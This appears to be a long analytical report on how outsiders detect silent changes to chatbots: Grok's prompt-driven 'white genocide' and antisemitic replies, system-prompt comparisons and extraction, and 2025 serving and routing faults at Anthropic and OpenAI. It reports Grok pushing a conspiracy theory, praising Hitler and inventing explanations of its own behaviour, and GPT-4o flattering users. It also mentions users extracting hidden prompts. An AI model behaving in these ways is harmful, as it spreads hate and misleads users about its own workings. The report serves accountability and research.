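According to xAI, someone changed the prompt for Grok's X bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. Grok then began replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had repeatedly promoted. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. NZCity lists replies to a selfie of a new haircut and a photo of a dog clearing a jump. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with first documenting the pattern, on the same day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies had stopped within a few hours.

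Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial". She told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, that it didn't seem to matter what anyone asked.

Users could tell something was wrong without comparing Grok's replies to earlier ones, because the replies had no connection to the questions. Suppose an unchanged Grok would bring up South Africa in one of every 100,000 replies about baseball or haircuts, and the altered one did so in half of them. A single off-topic reply about South Africa would then be 50,000 times as likely to occur with the altered Grok as with the unchanged one. The off-topic replies were also about the same subject and publicly visible, so anyone on X could scroll through Grok's replies and find more.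 In a private app, each user would have seen only one strange answer and might have blamed a glitch or her own wording.

The February instruction was harder to notice because it affected a narrow set of questions and produced believable answers. Users found it mainly because Grok displayed its reasoning and printed its prompt.

### Was the change unauthorized?

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It wrote that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its further claim that someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised stricter checks and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts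 on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated history of every edit.

The evidence fits a changed prompt well. Grok's replies kept mentioning the same few topics, such as the song "Kill the Boer" and the campaign group AfriForum, but in different words each time, as one would expect if every request contained the same instruction and the model wrote a new answer to it. A prompt edit would also explain why the behavior began suddenly and ended within hours.

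xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorized" is much harder to test, partly because the word can mean two things. It can mean that the change skipped the review process, which is plausible because a reviewer who tried a few ordinary questions would probably have spotted the problem. It can also mean that nobody in charge wanted the change. Grok's replies can't be used to check this, because a senior person can skip a review too. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI's statement also described the instruction without quoting it.

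Musk's views are a reason to suspect him, but they don't show that he ordered the edit. The researcher Renée DiResta noted that he was posting on X about South African politics but hadn't directly acknowledged Grok's behavior there. The February incident makes it more believable that a lone employee made the edit, because by Babuschkin's account one person had already changed the prompt without asking. xAI therefore also had three months' warning that this could happen.

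Someone deleted many of the off-topic replies, which were the best public record of when the fault began. Outsiders might otherwise have checked at least the 3:15 a.m. start time by finding the earliest one.

### Grok's own explanation

Before xAI commented, Grok had attributed its behavior to instructions from the company, a claim that Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in their headline, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. VentureBeat, which warned against trusting the claim without other evidence, reproduced a version in which Grok wrote that its creators had told it to treat white genocide "as real and racially motivated". But when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to discuss the subject, Grok answered that it hadn't been programmed to promote any such conspiracy theory, according to eWEEK.

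A language model can copy text from its system prompt, sometimes exactly. It has no record of who wrote that text or why, so when a user asks why it gave an odd reply, it writes a plausible explanation that may be only partly right. Grok was right that it had been given an instruction, but it described an order to treat the genocide claim as real. That doesn't fit its many replies that called the claim "debated" and mentioned South African courts that had rejected it.

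The line that users extracted in February was better evidence because other people could try to reproduce its specific wording, and xAI then confirmed it. For May, The Decoder shows a screenshot of a temporary system prompt "according to Grok", but no confirmation from xAI.

### July 7 and 8: antisemitic posts

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to the published prompts. One instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another instructed it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it had good evidence for them.

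On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, and called itself "MechaHitler". Many of these replies followed provocation. In one thread, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". But some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

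Again, the replies were public and shocking enough that users spread screenshots within hours. But each post was weaker evidence of a new change than a reply about South Africa under a post about a haircut, because users were deliberately provoking Grok, and it had already cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll in May.

Most observers blamed Sunday's edit. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the edit appeared to have caused the behavior, and the programmer Simon Willison's "best guess" was that the two lines quoted above were responsible.

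Late on Friday, July 11, xAI gave a different cause. It blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that prepares the bot's input before the model receives it. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, and unintentionally added 11 old instructions to that input. xAI noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m., so the fault was live for just over 16 hours. The company said no other Grok service was affected.

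xAI said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It named three of the 11:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. This fits Musk's July 9 remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and would also explain why provocation worked so well. But xAI published no results from the ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

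The update can't explain everything Grok wrote that week. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* describes a reply in which Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Grok posted it before Sunday evening's edit, more than a day before the faulty code went live. The reply was milder than Tuesday's posts, so xAI may be right that the update caused the sudden escalation, but Grok already had some tendency to repeat antisemitic claims.

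xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is true only of the trigger. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. That's a strong claim to make about every other model, but a model with firmer safety training would probably have resisted instructions to match a user's tone when the tone was hateful.

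Grok's explanation of its own behavior was no more reliable in July than in May. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, its replies attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's explanation. When asked for its surname, its successor, Grok 4, searched the internet, found the viral story about "MechaHitler", and sometimes gave that as the answer. A chatbot that can search may therefore repeat news coverage as if it were knowledge of itself.

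### What the public repository showed

The July incident was the first real test of the GitHub repository that xAI had opened in May. Outsiders can compare the repository's dated edits with the events in xAI's statement.

| Time (Pacific) | Public repository | xAI's account of the bot on X |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, 4:01 p.m. | Lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims added | Not mentioned |
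| July 7, about 11 p.m. | No matching edit | Code update adds 11 old instructions |
| July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | No matching edit | xAI disables the bot |
| July 8, evening | "Politically incorrect" line removed | Not mentioned |
| July 11, late | The line about offending people appears nowhere in the history | xAI names the three harmful lines |

The repository did not show the cause that xAI later gave. Willison looked for the line about offending people and found that it had never been in the published prompts. The repository did contain a different edit, made 31 hours before the faulty update, that looked like an obvious explanation. xAI's removal of the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday evening strengthened that impression. Ars Technica reported in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* that a Bluesky user, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, had pointed out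 the removal.

Sunday's edit may still have contributed. xAI didn't say whether its ablations included those lines, and its later actions were inconsistent. The Decoder found that xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt but kept a version of it for Grok 4, which launched a day after the antisemitic posts.

Some evidence supports xAI's claim that the added instructions were old. One of them told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune (2025) reports that xAI had put a similar warning in the prompt two months earlier. It is less clear where the line about offending people came from. If xAI stopped using it before the repository opened, the repository's history couldn't contain it. If xAI used it after that, the company broke its promise to publish the prompts. xAI's statement gives no dates that would settle this.

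Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates would prevent forgotten edits, but they might not have revealed this fault. The extra instructions came from other code in the harness, so even a current copy of the prompt file could have left them out. To show them, xAI would have had to publish the complete text the model received.

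The repository was more useful for studying changes that xAI had published. According to The Decoder, The New York Times used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions under old versions of the prompt. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt but made a definite claim under the July 6 prompt. The Times couldn't have recreated the July 8 bot from published prompts alone, because the 11 instructions weren't among them. Now that xAI has listed them, anyone could test them on hostile threads, with and without the three lines it blamed. Such a test could show that the lines can cause the behavior, but not that they were in the bot's input on July 8.

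A few days later, xAI announced two problems with Grok 4: its answers about its surname and its habit of searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The repository worked as intended, because Willison (2025) could match each problem to a new line in the prompts. In one, xAI told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Willison also noticed that xAI later added "even when asked" to the line addressing the surname problem.

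In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed its repository of Grok prompts as last updated on November 18, 2025. Either the prompts had not changed for almost ten months, or xAI had stopped publishing the changes.

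## What system prompts reveal when they are published or extracted

Willison could match xAI's July 2025 fixes to particular lines because he had dated copies of Grok's prompts. The same method works for any chatbot if someone can get two dated copies of its system prompt and run a diff, which lists the lines that appear in only one copy. If both copies are genuine and come from the same kind of chat, any difference proves that the provider changed the model's input between the two dates.

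The wording of a system prompt often suggests why its makers added an instruction. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid, and suggests reading a prompt as a list of things the model used to do. If Quill's makers add the line "do not make the user's letters apologetic", the tenant can guess that other people had complained too, but she can't tell from the line whether it worked.

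### The ChatGPT prompt before and after the April 2025 patch

OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt, which it put in place late on April 27. It published neither the old prompt nor the new one. Willison asked whether anyone had extracted both, and Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had. Willison (2025) posted the differences on April 29 in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

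In the old version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, keep the conversation natural and show curiosity. One sentence read "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the new version, OpenAI replaced this passage with instructions to be warm but honest, stay professional and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

Even a reader unaware of the complaints could have learned from the new text that OpenAI considered flattery a problem and was trying to reduce it. OpenAI confirmed this on May 2, when it described the prompt change as a quick way to limit the harm.

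The old text was easier to misread. Its line about matching the user's vibe seemed a plausible cause of the sycophancy, since a model that matches the user's mood may well praise whatever the user is excited about, and OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin had blamed the system message used at launch. Willison introduced the old passage as part of the prompt "that caused the sycophancy". When OpenAI's first post about the episode didn't mention the line, he wrote that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe that removing it was part of the fix. OpenAI later said the line was not the cause, and Willison added a correction. Other observers had reported that the line was much older than the April update, and a copy of the prompt dated March 27 already contains it.

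The mistake came from comparing prompts from the wrong dates. Pliny's copies showed what OpenAI changed when it fixed the flattery. To find out whether a prompt edit had started it, someone would have needed copies from before and after the rollout on April 24 and 25. If both contained the line, adding it can't have started the flattery.

The old line might still have contributed, because the April model could have responded to it with more flattery than the March model did. OpenAI could have checked by testing both models with both prompts, but its account of the episode includes no such test.

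OpenAI eventually traced the fault to training, which comparing prompts could not have revealed. Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had changed the model's weights as well as its prompt. Identical prompts therefore don't show that a service stayed the same, because the provider could have replaced the model, sent requests to a different one or introduced a bug in the serving stack.

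### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* describes Anthropic's pledge to publish notes whenever it changed the prompts. xAI opened its prompt repository about nine months later, so Neowin (2025) was wrong to call xAI the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public.

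Anthropic now has a page for each model, with dated entries for its system prompt. It seems to update these pages promptly when it launches a model. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and within two days *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compared the new prompt with the previous one. Anthropic also records some edits between launches, such as a January 18, 2026 change to Claude Haiku 4.5's October prompt. Readers can't tell from these pages whether an edit appears on the day it takes effect. To check, they would need a dated copy of the prompt from the app itself.

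The published text is also only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic explains on its index page that, for current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including all those with web search on. Another Anthropic copy of the page lacks this warning, so its readers could easily have assumed that the published prompt applied to every chat.

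The published prompts don't apply to the API, and Anthropic leaves the descriptions of Claude's tools out of them. When Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools, it named 23, including web search, weather and recipe displays.

A diff of published prompts can mislead because the published text may leave out some instructions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, September 2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had removed the passage about ending conversations with abusive users, which contained the only mention of the tool for doing so. From the diff alone, Willison might have concluded that Claude could no longer end a conversation. But when he asked Fable 5.1, its answer included detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to separate blocks of text that follow the core prompt and depend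 on which features are switched on.

Fable 5.1 described a procedure that wasn't in its published prompt, so Anthropic had probably moved the instruction to an unpublished part. But models' accounts of their own input can be wrong, as Grok's were in 2025.

xAI's repository was in one way more complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that it covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature for explaining posts. It also included text that xAI inserts before API requests.

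But by September 2026, xAI had not updated the repository for ten months. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public archive of extracted prompts, includes one for Grok 4.2, a model missing from the institute's list. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat systems, so he had either overlooked xAI or no longer counted it.

The institute found no published system prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Prompts for coding tools are often public, because several companies publish the tools' source code. The details come from Willison's blog collection *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* and from xAI's GitHub page.

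| Company | Prompt for its chat app | Prompt for its coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One core version for each current model | Unpublished |
| xAI | Repository last updated in November 2025 | Harness code is public |
| OpenAI | Unpublished | In the public code of Codex |
| Google | Unpublished | In the public code of Gemini CLI |

OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 include a good example of Willison's warning signs. They forbid the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

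### Checking an extracted prompt

Users also obtain unpublished prompts by getting the chatbot to write them out, as they did with Grok in February 2025. But the chatbot may skip passages, paraphrase them, or invent plausible instructions.

One way to check whether an extracted prompt is real is to extract it several times in separate conversations, because a model is unlikely to invent exactly the same page of instructions twice. In July 2025, Willison tried a few approaches on ChatGPT's new study mode, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably real.

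Even when repeated attempts extract identical text, it may not be the model's own system prompt. In July 2025, a user got what looked like a system prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. Another user had asked Grok 4 Heavy whether its instructions forbade it to reveal them, and it had answered "Yes." Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction, then added that a display bug might have been hiding the text. The "Yes" was weak evidence of a restriction because models often agree with leading questions.

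Copies of a system prompt found in several places aren't necessarily independent. *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025) describes a supposed GPT-5 prompt that appeared on GitHub one day and on Reddit the next. The Reddit version may have been copied from GitHub, and OpenAI had not confirmed the text.

For Claude, testers can also compare the extracted text with an official version. If an extraction reproduces Anthropic's published section word for word, testers have more reason to trust the unpublished tool descriptions that came with it. They have to keep web search off, or the model might find the official page and copy it.

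A model's behavior can also be evidence that an extracted prompt is real. In August 2025, Tommy Hughes extracted a hidden prompt that OpenAI seemed to be adding to GPT-5 requests through the API. It contained the current date and set "oververbosity", the default level of detail, to 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't extract the prompt, but GPT-5 gave him the correct date without being supplied it, even when he added his own system prompt. This is strong evidence of some hidden text, because a model can't learn today's date from its training. GPT-5 also gave its verbosity as about 3 out of 10, which matches Hughes's copy but is weaker evidence, because 3 is an easy guess for a fairly concise setting.

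Pliny's ChatGPT prompts are fairly credible by these standards. Fortune (2025) reported only that he claimed to have obtained the hidden prompt, while The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, wrote that thanks to him "we know exactly what OpenAI modified". The newsletter and Willison both relied on Pliny, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The match between the new text and the repair McLaughlin announced is better evidence. In its later denial, OpenAI also treated the line about the user's vibe as a real part of the prompt.

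People who extract system prompts sometimes edit them. *Claude's System Prompt* (Breunig, 2025) quotes Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who had reformatted a Claude prompt to make it more readable and kept a separate file closer to the original. Differences between two edited copies may therefore come from whoever edited them rather than from the provider.

When a program runs on the user's own computer, intercepting its requests, as Huang did, is more reliable than asking the model to repeat its prompt. Willison read Claude Code's prompt this way. The intercepted requests can still lack text that the company adds on its own servers.

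### Whether a line has any effect

Even an authentic line in a system prompt may change a model's behavior a great deal or not at all. OpenAI used system instructions to build study mode, which turns ChatGPT into a tutor. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7 contained short fixes for well-known mistakes, such as an instruction to number each letter when counting. Breunig (2025) found in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* that Anthropic had removed all of these fixes for Claude 4. He asked the new model how many R's are in "strawberry", a question that had often fooled earlier models, and it still answered correctly. Presumably Anthropic had fixed the weakness in training.

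A company may remove a line from a system prompt because the model no longer needs it or because the company has changed its mind, and a diff doesn't show which. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It dropped the line for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer tended to use those words. The line returned in the prompt for Fable 5.1.

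Occasionally one trial is enough to show that a system prompt affects a model's replies. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl, which Claude probably would not have suggested without the example.

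To measure the effect of most instructions, such as one to be brief or less flattering, a tester has to send the same requests to one model through the API with and without the line in the system prompt. Suppose Quill flatters the user in 30% of 200 answers with the line and 18% of 200 without it. The difference is almost three standard errors, so the line probably affects how often Quill flatters the user. The result may not carry over exactly to the app, where the model also receives text that the tester doesn't have.

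People who write system prompts may not know what each line does. The security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 with a long system prompt to find a flaw in Linux. He compared writing the prompt to saying a prayer, and said he hadn't run enough tests to know whether it helped or hurt.

### The arguments over secrecy

Willison wants providers to publish everything they feed into a model, partly because he considers prompts the best manuals for these products. He wrote that if OpenAI published its prompts as Anthropic does, nobody would need tricks to extract them. Igor Babuschkin took a similar position at xAI. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

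The commercial argument for keeping system prompts secret is that a good prompt is hard to write and competitors could copy it. Tech.co notes that people often think of system prompts as the "secret sauce" of chatbots. According to Willison, Anthropic chose not to publish Claude Code's prompts.

Others would rather ask for a description of how a model should behave than for its prompt. OpenAI publishes such a description, the *Model Spec* (2025), and writes there that it is the company's main means of transparency. It promises more transparency when it changes behavior significantly, for instance through system messages. Lambert would also rather have a model spec than the details of a prompt. He quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who says developers write tests first and then find a prompt that passes them. A prompt's wording may therefore reveal less about a company's aims than the tests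 would.

A model spec is a poor way to detect silent changes. OpenAI's spec discouraged sycophancy both when GPT-4o was becoming more flattering and when OpenAI was repairing it, so someone who monitored only the spec would have noticed neither change. The spec did help in April 2025 by showing that OpenAI hadn't intended the flattery.

The commercial argument for keeping prompts secret is also weaker now that *System Prompts Leaks* offers prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A competitor can read those copies and test whether the ideas work, even if some of the wording is wrong. Users and researchers who want to know what changed on a particular date need an accurate copy, and usually only the provider can confirm that a copy is accurate.

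## Routing and serving faults at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

A model's answers can change even when its provider hasn't changed the weights or system prompt, if requests reach a faulty server or another model. In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack damaged some of Claude's answers. That same month, the software that chooses which model answers in ChatGPT broke on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. Seven weeks later, ChatGPT users discovered that another model was answering some of their messages to GPT-4o.

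### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own software adjustments, so a fault can degrade answers from one group of servers without affecting the rest. In its September 17 postmortem, Anthropic described a routing fault, a corruption fault and a token-selection fault, which overlapped in late August.

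The routing fault began on August 5, when some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below one request in 250,000.

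A configuration error on TPU servers caused the corruption fault. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The token-selection fault was the hardest to diagnose. Before Claude's software draws the next token, it narrows the choice to the most likely candidates, keeping just enough to cover, typically, 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding these candidates takes time because the calculation is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that could make small mistakes about the least likely ones. A bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most likely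 token.

Suppose Quill gives "boiler" a 90% probability of being the next word, "heating" 6%, and all other words 4% combined. If the software loses "boiler", it rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. "Heating" then has a 60% chance, and the other words, which Quill would rarely use there, have a combined 40% chance.

Anthropic exposed this bug while fixing another one. In December 2024, its engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced that problem to rounding. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding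 the bug in the approximate method.

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both); rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12 | Not published |

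Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite these faults in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* as a reason for outsiders to monitor APIs with statistical tests. They write that the faults stayed undetected for weeks "despite affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at peak". But for most of those weeks the share of requests affected was 0.8%, and Anthropic began deploying its fix four days after the peak.

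### Why users' reports conflicted

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that if one request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably would too. Suppose 1,000 people each send Quill 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors fell at random, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would notice nothing, so when the eight said Quill was broken, almost everyone they asked would disagree.

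Claude's routing was between these extremes. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults made symptoms differ by model and platform. In the last week of August, a Sonnet 4 user could have received vaguely worse answers or stray Thai characters, while a Haiku 3.5 user saw odd word choices and a Bedrock customer saw almost nothing wrong. Repeating a prompt was not a reliable test, because the token-selection bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, which vary with traffic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether Anthropic's engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

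Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the drop in quality. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, such as by correcting a syntax error when code fails to run, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect the problem. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a test has 1,000 questions, and Claude answers 90% correctly on a normal server but only 45% on a wrong one, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by about 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two runs would be about 1.3 points. Anthropic would have needed more than 50,000 questions per run for the drop to equal two standard errors.

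At 16%, the score would fall by about 7 points. The same test would easily detect that drop, but only if it ran during the bad hours and on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Engineers would normally investigate complaints by reading the conversations behind them, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit that access, especially when the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. Users who complained on Reddit without pressing the thumbs-down button therefore gave engineers little to examine. Complaints spiked on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change had seemed routine.

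After Anthropic found the token-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, user complaints about Opus 3 led it to roll back the code on that model too. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

### What the confirmation proved

Anthropic first told users about part of the problem on August 29, according to *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice from the outage-tracking service IsDown. Anthropic acknowledged lower-quality answers from Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28 and attributed them to a new version of its serving software. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison calculated that the problem lasted 56.5 hours and found the admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The dates and models match the corruption fault. If it was the same fault, Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted answers for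 about five days after Anthropic had fixed Opus 4.1.

On September 9 (UTC), Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that the routing bug had lasted until September 4 and that it had resolved the incident. According to the postmortem, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until as late as September 16. Some people may therefore have had requests misrouted after reading that the problem was over.

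Many users took the notice as confirmation of their complaints. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post from the same day, lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code and adds that users hadn't been imagining it. But the faults can't explain every bad answer in August. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answered 5% of requests badly. Even if every misrouted answer was bad, misrouting would have caused only about one in seven bad answers in early August, though about four in five in the worst hour, on August 31. A complaint from August 31 is therefore much more likely to be about the fault than one from August 10.

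Some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering Claude's quality to save money. Anthropic replied that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't verify this, though no evidence contradicts it. But the corruption fault and the token-selection fault both involved optimizations that made Claude faster to run. Users who blamed efficiency measures were therefore partly right about the source, even if nobody intended the result. Anthropic later replaced the approximate token-selection method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

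### The broken switch at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to VentureBeat, a router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano or pro), with an optional thinking mode for harder problems. Some users soon posted examples of the model's mistakes in math and spelling. On August 8, Altman wrote that "the autoswitcher broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (full post in Willison, 2025).

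Users couldn't have diagnosed the router fault from the answers they received. They had no earlier GPT-5 answers for comparison, and Information Age (2025) noted that previous models had also made mistakes on the same kinds of task. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reports a more specific symptom, that the router kept choosing weaker variants unless people added a phrase such as "think harder". But a working router would probably respond to that phrase too, so an improved answer wouldn't prove that the router was broken.

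Altman confirmed the fault but didn't say how many hours it lasted or how many messages went to the wrong variant. In the same post, he announced changes to how the switcher chose between models. If GPT-5 did better on August 8, users couldn't tell whether OpenAI had repaired the switcher or set it to choose the stronger model more often. Expectations also played a part in the poor reception. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) observed that OpenAI's leaders had been raising them throughout the long wait for the model.

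### GPT-4o messages answered by another model

On August 8, Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, but in late September users again had to work this out themselves.

On September 2, OpenAI wrote that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them. On September 27, a user investigation on X reported that ChatGPT was sending messages to a model named `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI hadn't documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent write-up by lex-au, says the evidence was telemetry, or technical data about how the app handled each message. A model name in such data is much stronger evidence of a switch than a feeling that GPT-4o had turned cold, but it doesn't show how often the switch happened or what triggered it.

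OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed most of the finding. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on September 28, he said OpenAI had started testing a safety router that could switch from the chosen model to "a reasoning model or GPT-5" for sensitive and emotional topics. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. He didn't mention `gpt-5-chat-safety` by name or give the share of messages affected. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" was a much broader category than acute distress. GPT-4o users who mentioned an ordinary bad week had no reason to think the September 2 announcement applied to them.

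Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This check can mislead users when each message is routed separately. If GPT-5 answers an emotional message and the user then asks which model she is talking to, that question may go back to GPT-4o because it isn't emotional. The reply could then correctly name GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 wrote the previous one.

One user reported an experience that didn't match Turley's description. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, the user complained of being stuck on a limited GPT-5 whatever the topic. Support staff said this was part of the safety routing test, but the user suspected a bug. Alternatively, the router may have kept reacting to something earlier in the conversation.

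Subscribers objected mainly to losing a choice they were paying for. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater", and users could not turn the routing off. OpenAI had a serious reason for the routing, because GPT-4o had a record of flattering people and encouraging delusions. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features. OpenAI could have kept the router and labeled each rerouted answer.

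### Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2

A clearer case followed in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on February 5. On February 12, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that the service had become much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". He switched on detailed logging in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found the model for a completed response recorded as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

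The log is much better evidence than the change in speed. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user had reported that the new model was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, so a slow answer wasn't evidence that the older model had produced it. The subscriber later wrote that the difference was apparent enough for him to now notice the switch quickly. He could have tested this by writing down a guess for each session before opening the log.

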